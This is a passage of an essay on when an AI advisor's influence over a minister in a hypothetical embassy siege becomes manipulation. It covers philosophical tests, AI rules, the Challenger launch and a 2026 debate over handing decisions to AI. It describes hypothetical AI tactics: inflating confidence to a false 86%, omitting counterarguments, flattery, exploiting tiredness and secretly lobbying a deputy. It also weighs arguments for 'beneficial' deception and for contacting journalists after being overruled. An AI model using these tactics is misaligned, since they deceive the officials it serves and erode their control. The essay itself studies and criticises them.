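Tarsney designed a test specifically for AI, under which a statement is manipulative if it tends to move people away from the choice they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to their beliefs. Conditions are semi-ideal when people have seen all the available relevant information and have had enough time to think about it. People need not reason perfectly, so researchers could come close to creating these conditions.

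The test is what the person, if fully informed, would endorse for someone in their actual situation. A minister who had seen everything would not need to wait for another satellite image, but might agree that the real minister, who hadn't, was right to wait.

Tarsney thinks AI should meet a stricter standard than people do. We tolerate a lawyer who claims to be sure of a client's innocence, partly because we expect lawyers to say this and can allow for it. People also have roughly similar abilities, which limits how far they can exploit each other with mild deception. An AI system might be much more persuasive than the people it advises, and it can speak to millions of them.

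Tarsney counts information as available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. Much of what matters in a siege is secret, so a foreign ministry using the test would also have to count intelligence that the minister could lawfully see.

The more serious problem is that the test considers only which choice people end up making. Suppose a fully informed minister would choose to evacuate. Under the test, none of the eight tactics would be manipulative with respect to that choice, including the false 86%. If the minister would instead choose to stay for the sake of the alliance, even an honest argument for evacuating would be manipulative if it tended to work.

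The deception test catches some of what this misses. Suppose the informed minister would put the chance of the city falling at 70%. If the false 86% moves a doubtful minister from 20% to 40%, it isn't deceptive about the siege, because 40% is closer to 70%. If it moves a more receptive minister from 65% to 80%, it is deceptive about the siege, because the error grows from 5 points to 10. But in both cases the figure is deceptive about the system's own estimate, and a minister who needs to know how far to trust the system would care about that too.

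### How the verdicts compare

The table uses the looser version of bypassing reason, Noggle's 1996 version of trickery, and the version of pressure in which refusing has a negative consequence. "If it misdirects" means the tactic is manipulative only if it leads the minister away from the choice they would endorse if they were better informed.

| What the system does | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference | Tarsney's test |
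|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its warning | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends on why | If it misdirects |
| Gives a vivid, true example | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on why | If it misdirects |
| Frames the options as losses | Yes | Depends on the aim | No | Yes | Probably | If it misdirects |
| Inflates its confidence | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If it misdirects |
| Leaves out the best counterargument | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If it misdirects |
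| Waits until the minister is tired | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes | If it misdirects |
| Flatters the minister | Yes | Yes | No | If subtle | Yes | If it misdirects |
| Lobbies the deputy | No | If it hides its role | Possibly | If it hides its role | Depends on why | If it misdirects |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. It is unclear whether inflated confidence bypasses reason, because the minister may reason well from the false number. Waiting until the minister is tired counts as trickery if, as Michael Cholbi suggests, exhaustion can make people form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. For indifference, "depends on why" means the verdict depends on whether the system chose the method to help the minister see a reason. For example, a system might approach the deputy because the deputy knows the region and can find mistakes in the forecast, or because the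 minister never says no to the deputy.

There is broad agreement that an AI advisor should not inflate its confidence, omit the counterargument, flatter the minister or exploit their tiredness. Using a vivid, true example is the easiest tactic to defend. Repetition and framing are the most disputed, and whether either is acceptable depends heavily on details that a short description leaves out.

A ministry may not need to settle the definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. A minister plausibly has a right to accurate advice from their advisors, and that right would be enough to rule out the false 86%, whether or not we call it manipulation.

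### When a nudge gives a reason

Framing the options as losses is a kind of nudge, a way of presenting a choice that influences people without removing options or significantly changing incentives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate.

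An AI system can't avoid choosing some wording, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever wording frightens the minister most. Nudges are sometimes defended on the similar ground that the surgeon has to choose some wording, and every wording may influence the patient. Noggle answers with an example about a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival job candidate out of the door on the way to an interview.

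Neil Levy defends nudging more ambitiously in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, rejecting the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to mental processes that evolved or developed to respond to reasons. If he is right, refusing to nudge can itself threaten people's autonomy by depriving them of good reasons.

Suppose the system puts the cut supply road at the top of a forty-page briefing. This nudges the minister to think about the road first. It also signals that the system considers the road the most important fact, which is useful to a minister with ten minutes to read. But the signal is useful only if the system ranks facts by importance. If it ranks them by how likely they are to secure agreement, the order misleads the minister.

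Levy's argument is less convincing for the loss frame. "A 70% chance of losing the embassy" and "a 30% chance of keeping it" describe the same risk. The choice of words might hint that the system recommends leaving, but the minister already has that recommendation. If the wording sways the minister any further, it does so without adding a reason. Stating both figures together would be just as informative and harder to object to.

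Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them. Many mental shortcuts are good rules, and people can abandon them when they see a better way to think. But Parmer notes that this creates a different danger, because designers can use that good reasoning to lead people towards the designers' own goals. For example, a minister may be right to read the top of a briefing first, but that gives a lot of power to whoever decides what goes there.

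### When good arguments are disrespectful

Persuasion can be objectionable even when it isn't manipulative. The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic, as when someone offers reasons because they distrust the other person's ability to find or weigh them. Doing so can convey that distrust and deprive the other person of the chance to work through the question alone. The listener may have grounds to resent the intrusion even if every reason is true and relevant.

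If a minister asks for an hour to think about an evacuation and an AI advisor immediately sends twelve excellent arguments for leaving, it takes over the time the minister wanted for independent thought, even though it hasn't deceived the minister or exploited a weakness. It may also imply that the minister would get the answer wrong without help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone keeps giving rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide and has said the arguments are unwelcome. Noggle considers this excessive influence but not manipulation. His 1996 article also notes that an honest counsellor can be pushy, cruel or disrespectful of someone's right to reject advice.

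Tsai's objection is weaker in government than in private life. Ministers employ advisors to tell them things they have missed, and a mistake about the embassy could kill people who have no say in the decision. Distrust can also be reasonable if the minister has misread a report. Offering reasons is then part of an advisor's job, and staying silent could be a serious failure.

The objection is stronger when the disagreement is about values. If the minister doesn't know that the supply road has been cut, the system should say so. But if the minister knows all the facts and accepts more risk for the sake of the alliance, a system that keeps arguing for caution begins to treat the minister's priorities as an error. It could reasonably check once that the minister understands what is at stake. After that, being accurate about the siege gives it no special authority to decide how much the alliance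 is worth.

### The rules that apply to AI systems

Lawmakers and AI companies need rules on manipulation even though philosophers disagree about it. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

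The European Commission's guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, so the vivid, true example should be allowed. Inflating confidence and hiding the relief column are the most likely to count as deceptive techniques. But the requirement of significant harm is hard to meet. If a false 86% led to a cautious evacuation that harmed nobody, the system might not have broken this rule. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could exempt some systems that advise on crises.

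Anthropic sets broader standards for its own model in Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. It also should not convey more confidence than it has or create false impressions through selective emphasis. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

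This combines parts of several philosophical accounts. The rule on emotions resembles Noggle's idea that emotions should fit the situation, and the disclosure test resembles the hidden-influence account. Together they exclude the false 86%, the missing relief column, the late-night request and the flattery, and would also exclude secretly lobbying the deputy. They give less guidance on how often Claude may repeat an honest warning.

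OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the 2025 editions, it had treated deliberate omissions as a form of lying if they would materially change a user's understanding, and had told models not to flatter users. The values of honesty and human agency support the same rules, but broad values leave more to a model's judgement. In the embassy case, a model might cite care for the staff to justify another warning, or human agency to justify accepting the minister's decision. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI makes the foundation, favours complying if the minister has clearly asked the system to stop.

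Google DeepMind's work separates the harm in an outcome from the harm in the process that leads to it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that deception and a lack of transparency always involve high process harm, because they bypass people's rational decision-making. The false 86% would therefore be harmful even if the evacuation went well, the case the EU's rule might miss. The company's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how it handles severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include harmful manipulation, where a model could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause harm on a severe scale. The framework helps the company decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but doesn't cover how the model should speak to a minister.

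| Rule or standard | What it most clearly excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Inflated confidence and the missing counterargument, if significant harm is likely | All eight tactics if significant harm is unlikely; repetition, framing and flattery in most cases |
| Anthropic's constitution | Inflated confidence, the missing counterargument, exploiting tiredness, flattery and secret lobbying | Repetition; a loss frame that is accurate |
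| OpenAI's Model Spec | Inflated confidence and the missing counterargument | Repetition, framing and open lobbying |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 work | Inflated confidence, the missing counterargument and other hidden methods | Repetition and open lobbying |

These entries apply general wording to cases the rules don't mention, so a court or company might disagree with some of them. None of the rules clearly forbids a vivid, true example or sets a limit on the number of honest warnings.

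Enforcing these standards inside a ministry is a separate problem, because a minister can't see what a system has left out. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems", separate AI systems that check statements and add missing context. With one of these, the minister could have learned about the relief column. He also proposes that AI-generated content identify the model, the prompt and the original output. In a ministry, the prompt could show that someone had told the system to secure approval for an evacuation, and the original output could show that a desk officer had changed "70%" to "very likely".

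### Whether benefit to the minister changes the verdict

So far, we have assumed that the system's goals match the minister's legitimate goals. If they do, its methods may not seem to matter when they help the minister. The strongest argument for this view comes from cases in which manipulation supports a person's own decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems to be protecting her choice.

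A minister could be in a similar position. Suppose the minister decided in calmer times to evacuate any embassy with more than a 50% chance of capture. The chance is now 70%, but the minister hesitates because an evacuation would be embarrassing. If honest arguments have failed and falsely reporting an 86% chance would save the staff, it is hard to insist that the system's honesty matters more than their lives. Sarah Buss argues more generally that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often harmless or even valuable in human relationships.

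Better average results could also be an argument for manipulation. If the system is usually right, a tactic that increases the minister's willingness to accept right and wrong recommendations by the same amount will improve decisions overall. So the case against beneficial manipulation can't be that it always makes decisions worse.

The strongest reply is that the benefit is in dispute, because the minister doubts that evacuation is best. The system would be using its own confidence to justify removing the minister's chance to find out whether it is wrong. If the system is usually wrong about sieges, the same tactic makes decisions worse, and the minister could not notice because the manipulation would have hidden the evidence.

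Tarsney makes a related argument against letting AI systems act paternalistically. To distinguish kind manipulation from harmful manipulation, someone has to make controversial judgements about what is rational and good. In practice, that would mean training AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. The company that trained the model, unlike a foreign minister, does not answer to a parliament for how much risk to take.

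Renzo's reply would apply even if the system were certainly right. Someone who manipulates you for your own good cares about your happiness, but doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This helps explain why manipulating Tonya can seem justified and still leave something to regret. It would have been better to help her without manipulation if that had been possible.

The benefit in the embassy case also goes mainly to the staff, not the minister. Saving them could be a strong reason to override a minister's wishes, but it doesn't show that the deception respected the minister. That reason is closer to the one for tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

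Benefit can therefore make manipulation less wrong, and in an extreme case might justify it, but it is still manipulation. An AI advisor has especially weak grounds for making such exceptions, because it would be relying on the same judgement that the minister has reason to question. It can often achieve the same benefit openly. A minister who expects to hesitate could ask the system in advance to quote the 50% rule back to them, in the minister's own words, whenever the risk exceeds 50%. The reminder might be uncomfortable, but the minister would know where it came from and why they were receiving it.

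## Whether a confident advisor should press harder

When a minister rejects a warning, a confident AI advisor can let the matter rest or press harder using only honest methods, such as stating the warning more bluntly, offering more evidence or asking for another meeting. Even honest pressing can be a mistake, because the advisor can be wrong and the minister may have good reasons to refuse.

### The night before the Challenger launch

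One argument for pressing harder is that people can suffer if the advisor gives up. If the minister keeps staff in the embassy and the capital falls, a system that warned of the danger only once has done little for them. Inquiries often criticise human advisors for warnings that were too weak or went to the wrong people.

The US space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a booster rocket. All seven people on board were killed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued against launching. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

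According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol first recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA officials objected, and one said he was appalled. They asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify the risk, but he had no data to do so and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then talked privately for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague explained the danger again, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. The managers reversed the recommendation, and nobody spoke up when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

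Repeating the argument more forcefully might not have helped. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay and said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. NASA officials told him it wasn't his concern.

The engineers lacked a fact that could settle the argument. That night, managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and saw no link with temperature. The Commission later compared all the flights and found damage on all 4 with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the 7 damaged flights would include the 4 coldest would be

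(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued that a simple graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. *Representation and Misrepresentation* defends the engineers, who had tried to get the temperatures for the earlier flights but didn't have them. An AI advisor with access to the flight records could have made the comparison in seconds. Without access, it could have asked NASA to wait until someone found the figures.

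The warning also failed to reach the people in charge. The launch director and three other senior officials told the Commission they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections. Even those who heard the engineers disagreed about what they had heard. After a call that afternoon, one NASA manager thought Thiokol had recommended a delay, while another thought it had only raised questions.

The Challenger disaster is therefore a good argument for pressing to get a decisive fact or to reach the person who decides, but a weaker one for repeating a conclusion to people who have already rejected it.

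### What makes governments heed warnings of war

We remember the ignored warning about Challenger because it was right. People rarely write about ignored warnings that turned out to be false, so famous disasters make pressing harder look better than it is.

Hindsight can also make past warnings look clearer than they were. In *Warning about War*, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto examine the common claim that governments had plenty of clear warnings before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Their chapter *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) found that most of the sources writers cite as warnings didn't contain one.

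Their final chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), reports that most analysis of foreign conflicts hedged its warnings, buried them in routine reporting or never presented them as warnings. It identifies six main influences on whether warnings persuade governments:

- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much the government has at stake in the country
- the ability and credibility of the officials who give the warning
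- whether a few highly credible outsiders, such as journalists, also raise the alarm
- how many other problems compete for attention
- what policymakers already believe

An advisor can control only some of these, but it can at least be clear. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) argues that vague words such as "could", "possibly" and "soon" weakened warnings about pandemics.

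The 2004 crisis in Darfur, a region of Sudan, offers better support for persistence. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019), another chapter of the book, treats it as a case of successful warning by Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's coordinator in Sudan. Credibility was necessary but not always enough. Success could also depend on trying repeatedly, finding other channels and taking career risks.

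An AI advisor can't fully copy a diplomat who risks a career to repeat a warning. Listeners learn that the diplomat is convinced, because few people would take that risk over a vague worry. An AI system risks nothing by sending a twelfth message, so the minister learns almost nothing from it that wasn't in the first. Using other channels is also more worrying when a machine does it, since a system that contacts journalists after a minister rejects its advice is no longer acting as an advisor.

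De Franco's essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022) recommends treating warnings as attempts to persuade particular people. Much of its advice suits an AI advisor, which should also be specific, build a track record and remember that a warning can arrive too early for a busy official to use. But De Franco also suggests that warners choose between terms such as "genocide" and "violence escalation" by which will make recipients pay attention and act. An AI advisor should choose the term that fits the evidence, because otherwise officials can't tell from its wording how grave the danger is.

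Open pressure can also backfire. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, reviewed experiments in which people knew someone was about to try to persuade them. If the subject mattered to them, they strengthened their own view in advance and resisted. A minister who expects another lecture about the embassy may think of reasons to stay beforehand.

### Arguments against pressing, and replies to them

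The minister can't tell whether a system that reports 95% confidence is well calibrated or overconfident. The same is true of an ambassador, and the ministry can at least score the system's past forecasts. Scoring helps with questions that resolve every few weeks, but the ministry has too few sieges to score, and current models' calibration on easier questions may not carry over to them.

A misaligned advisor, meaning one with goals its users don't share, would sound just as sure as an aligned one. If ministers learn to give way whenever a system insists, a misaligned or hacked system could exploit that habit. Quiet advice deserves the same suspicion, since a misaligned system could also do harm by playing down a real danger. But the suspicion matters less when the system recommends something people can check. A minister who orders a new satellite image of a bridge will see whether the bridge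 has fallen, even if the system that suggested the image can't be trusted.

Pressing harder is also riskier if many governments use the same model. Suppose 20 governments have embassies in the capital. If they use different advisors, each wrong 5% of the time and independently of the others, on average one government gets wrong advice per crisis. If they all use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all 20 get wrong advice at once. If half of them follow it, 10 embassies leave unnecessarily. If pressing raises that share to 80%, 16 leave, and their departure could cause the panic that brings the host government down.

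When 20 governments share one model, officials' different reactions to its advice provide some protection against its errors, and pressing harder removes part of that protection. The average number of governments with wrong advice is the same as with separate models, but the worst case is much worse because all 20 can get wrong advice at once. The arguments for pressing are that the shared model gives all 20 the right advice in 95% of cases and that its developer could correct a discovered fault everywhere at once.

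Finally, the authority to decide belongs to the official, who also has to answer for the result. After Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged using AI, critics objected that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT", according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025). Boisjoly similarly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's view and then decide.

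However, honest argument doesn't remove that authority, and a minister who hasn't understood the danger can't use it well. A clear warning can also strengthen accountability. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer says that better warnings would make it possible to hold decision-makers accountable for rejecting trustworthy sources. An advisor is therefore justified in making sure that the minister understands the warning, but not in continuing once the minister has understood it and still disagrees. If a subordinate has blocked the warning, as NASA's managers blocked Thiokol's objections, the advisor is also justified in taking it to the minister through an approved channel.

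### When pressing improves the result

Suppose a system recommends a risky rescue mission. Compared with rejecting the recommendation, following it gains 100 points if it is right and loses 900 if it is wrong. Without pressure, the minister follows such recommendations 50% of the time. Pressing raises this adherence level to 80%, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the system is right with probability r, pressing changes the average result by

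0.3 × [100r − 900(1 − r)].

Pressing harder helps on average only if the system is right more than 90% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time gains an average of 15 points by pressing. But if its stated confidence is 95% and it is right only 85% of the time, that error of ten percentage points means it loses an average of 15 points instead.

At 85%, the system shouldn't have recommended the mission. Even without pressure, the minister would follow the recommendation half the time and lose 25 points on average. A system whose calibration is in doubt should give the minister its forecast and evidence, but no recommendation.

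A small chance of misalignment has a similar effect. Suppose an aligned system is right 95% of the time and a misaligned one always recommends the wrong choice. If the chance of misalignment is above about 5%, overall accuracy falls below 90%, and pressing does more harm than good.

Before pressing, an advisor should ask how often it is right when this minister disagrees with it. That rate can be lower than its overall accuracy, because the minister may be good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose 95 of 100 recommendations are right and the minister rejects 50, including all 5 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 50 rejected recommendations, or 90%, are then right. If following a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as following a right one does good, persuading the minister to accept all 50 gains nothing.

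Evidence can change the result if it persuades people more when the advice is right. Suppose that showing the minister checkable evidence makes the minister 30 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when it is right, and 10 points more likely when it is wrong.

| How often the advice is right | Average effect of equal pressure | Average effect of checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +15 | +24 |
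| 90% | 0 | +18 |
| 85% | −15 | +12 |
| 75% | −45 | 0 |

The break-even point falls from 90% to 75%, and an advisor that wrongly estimates its accuracy at 95% can still do some good. The three-to-one ratio is only an assumption. Costello and colleagues found a ratio of about 11 to 5 under their accuracy rule, which would put the break-even point at about 80%, although they measured beliefs rather than decisions.

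The stakes matter as much as the method. With equal pressure, the break-even point is

loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong).

If a precaution gains 900 when it is needed and loses 100 when it isn't, pressing for it is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is needed is above 10%. The Challenger engineers faced a similar choice. If losing the shuttle and crew was 100 times as bad as a needless delay, a 1% risk was enough to justify waiting. Yet Boisjoly and the head of engineering both told the Commission they had felt they had to prove the launch would fail, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

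This doesn't justify pressing for every easy precaution. A system that pressed the minister on every 1% risk would raise dozens of alarms a month, and the minister would soon stop reading them.

### How institutions handle disagreement

Governments already have ways for advisors to object without taking over the decision. The US directive on analytic standards tells analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and name developments that would change their judgement. It also forbids them from shaping an assessment to promote a policy.

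US agencies can also record a dissent within a joint intelligence estimate. In an October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau said the evidence didn't make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but the United States invaded five months later. Recording a dissent lets people check later who was right, but it doesn't ensure that a government will heed it.

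NASA now has a formal process for disagreements like the one over Challenger. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a dissent needs a sound rationale and must be important enough for higher management to review, and the dissenter must ask for it to be recorded. Thinking that another option is slightly better doesn't qualify. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) says that a dissent can go up to the agency's head. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* adds that writing a disagreement down tends to make it less personal, and sometimes resolves it before it goes higher.

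Dissent channels often work less well in practice. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* examined them at six US agencies. Many employees called them a waste of time and feared retaliation, and there were few public examples of a dissent changing policy. An AI system has no career to protect, but a ministry could still replace it with one that agrees more often.

The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971. The Wall Street Journal reported that 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul used it in July 2021 to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. Kabul fell about a month later. The department's rules normally allow 30 to 60 working days for a full reply, which is far too long when a city could fall within weeks.

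In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy" as a way to bring disagreement in earlier. A leader hears from several advisors who actually favour different policies, while a neutral manager makes sure that each gets a fair hearing. George thought this needed enough time for debate and no large imbalance between the advocates in information, influence or skill. An AI system that has read every cable and can answer any point instantly would create such an imbalance if it argued against a tired ambassador. It might be more useful if it helped each advocate find evidence.

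A simpler method is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whether or not they believe the argument. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that this led to better decisions than relying on unchallenged expert advice. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really held a minority view prompted more original thinking than people playing a role. An official may likewise dismiss objections from a system told to argue the other side. Disagreement from a second system that made its own forecast should be harder to dismiss, if the two systems have different sources and training.

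### A sequence for an AI advisor

These practices suggest six steps for an AI advisor whose recommendation a minister has rejected:

1. **State the disagreement and its stakes plainly.** The system gives its forecast, what it thinks the minister believes, and what happens if either of them is wrong. It asks the minister to correct any misunderstanding.
2. **Find the fact on which the disagreement turns.** The system looks for something that would change the minister's mind or its own. If the minister accepts the forecast but is willing to take more risk, no fact will settle the matter, and the system should go to step 4.
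3. **Propose a quick check or a second opinion.** People should be able to carry out the check without relying on the system.
4. **Agree on signs that would reopen the decision.** They should be specific, such as the loss of a particular road, and appear while there is still time to act.
5. **Record the dissent.** A few sentences should give the forecast, the recommendation and the minister's reasons for rejecting it.
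6. **Accept the decision.** The system helps to carry it out and stops arguing unless an agreed sign or important new evidence appears.

The system can accept the minister's decision and still disagree with it. If the minister asks again, the system should give its honest forecast. But it shouldn't work more slowly on plans for staying or look for another official to persuade. If it can't in good conscience help with the decision, for example because the decision is plainly unlawful, it should say so openly and decline.

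The sequence still lets the system press hard in the early steps. It can insist that the minister hear about the danger in plain words and that someone make a ten-minute phone call, but it can't keep pressing until the minister gives in.

Not pressing harder will sometimes fail. A minister can refuse the check, reject the warning for a bad reason and lose the embassy. An advisor that kept pressing might have prevented this, but it would also press when it was wrong, and nobody yet has the records to show which case is more common in crises.

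### An hour to decide

Suppose the last flight out of the capital leaves in an hour. The minister will evacuate if the city is more likely than not to fall this week. The system's estimate of that chance is 70%, and the minister's is 45%.

By asking what each estimate depends on, the system finds that they disagree only about a bridge north of the city. Both think the chance of the city falling is 90% if the rebels have taken the bridge and 40% if they haven't. The system thinks there is a 60% chance that they have taken it, and the minister thinks 10%:

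- system: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%
- minister: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

Once the minister and the system know who holds the bridge, they will agree on what to do. The minister doesn't have to trust the system any more than before.

| Minutes left | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | The system states both forecasts and says that 40 staff could be trapped |
| 55 | They identify the bridge as the point in dispute |
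| 50 | The minister asks the defence attaché and an allied embassy who holds it, and staff start loading the cars |
| 30 | The answer arrives, or the minister decides without it |
| 25 | They agree on signs that would reopen the decision, and the system records any dissent |

Loading the cars keeps both options open while the minister waits for an answer. If none arrives and the minister decides to stay, the agreed signs must concern a route that staff can still use after the flight has left. The loss of the coast road would be a useful sign only if staff could get out before the rebels closed it.

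The time limit rules out a full debate between advisors, and Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise suggested that checking AI advice could slow a crisis meeting. A ministry should therefore agree beforehand on who can make the decision, who gives the second opinion and where to record a dissent. Five minutes might allow only a plain statement and a decision.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

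In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI systems far more capable than themselves. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters argue by analogy that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

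Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to give AI control where lives and safety depended on it, though society would need time to adapt. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

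Rival executives objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

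Amodei also accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) summarised this charge as "vibes-based" positioning. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

The embassy decision involves both things that Amodei separates. Forecasting whether the city will fall is a task, and a ministry could reasonably rely on a system with a good record at it. Deciding how much danger staff should face for the sake of an alliance is part of governing. The comparison with cars applies only to the forecast, and only weakly. Developers can count accidents over millions of journeys, and nearly everyone agrees that a journey should end without a crash. There is no such record for sieges, and no such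 agreement about how they should end.

Pressing could also move authority to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. A minister who gives way whenever the system presses its advice still signs every order, so the ministry can truthfully say that a human is in charge. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that people may come to depend on systems they no longer understand.

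A ministry could check whether the system persuades officials more often than its accuracy justifies by recording each official's decision before and after the system presses. If officials changed their minds in 90 of 100 disagreements, but the system turned out to be right in only 60 of those 90, they would have accepted wrong advice in the other 30.
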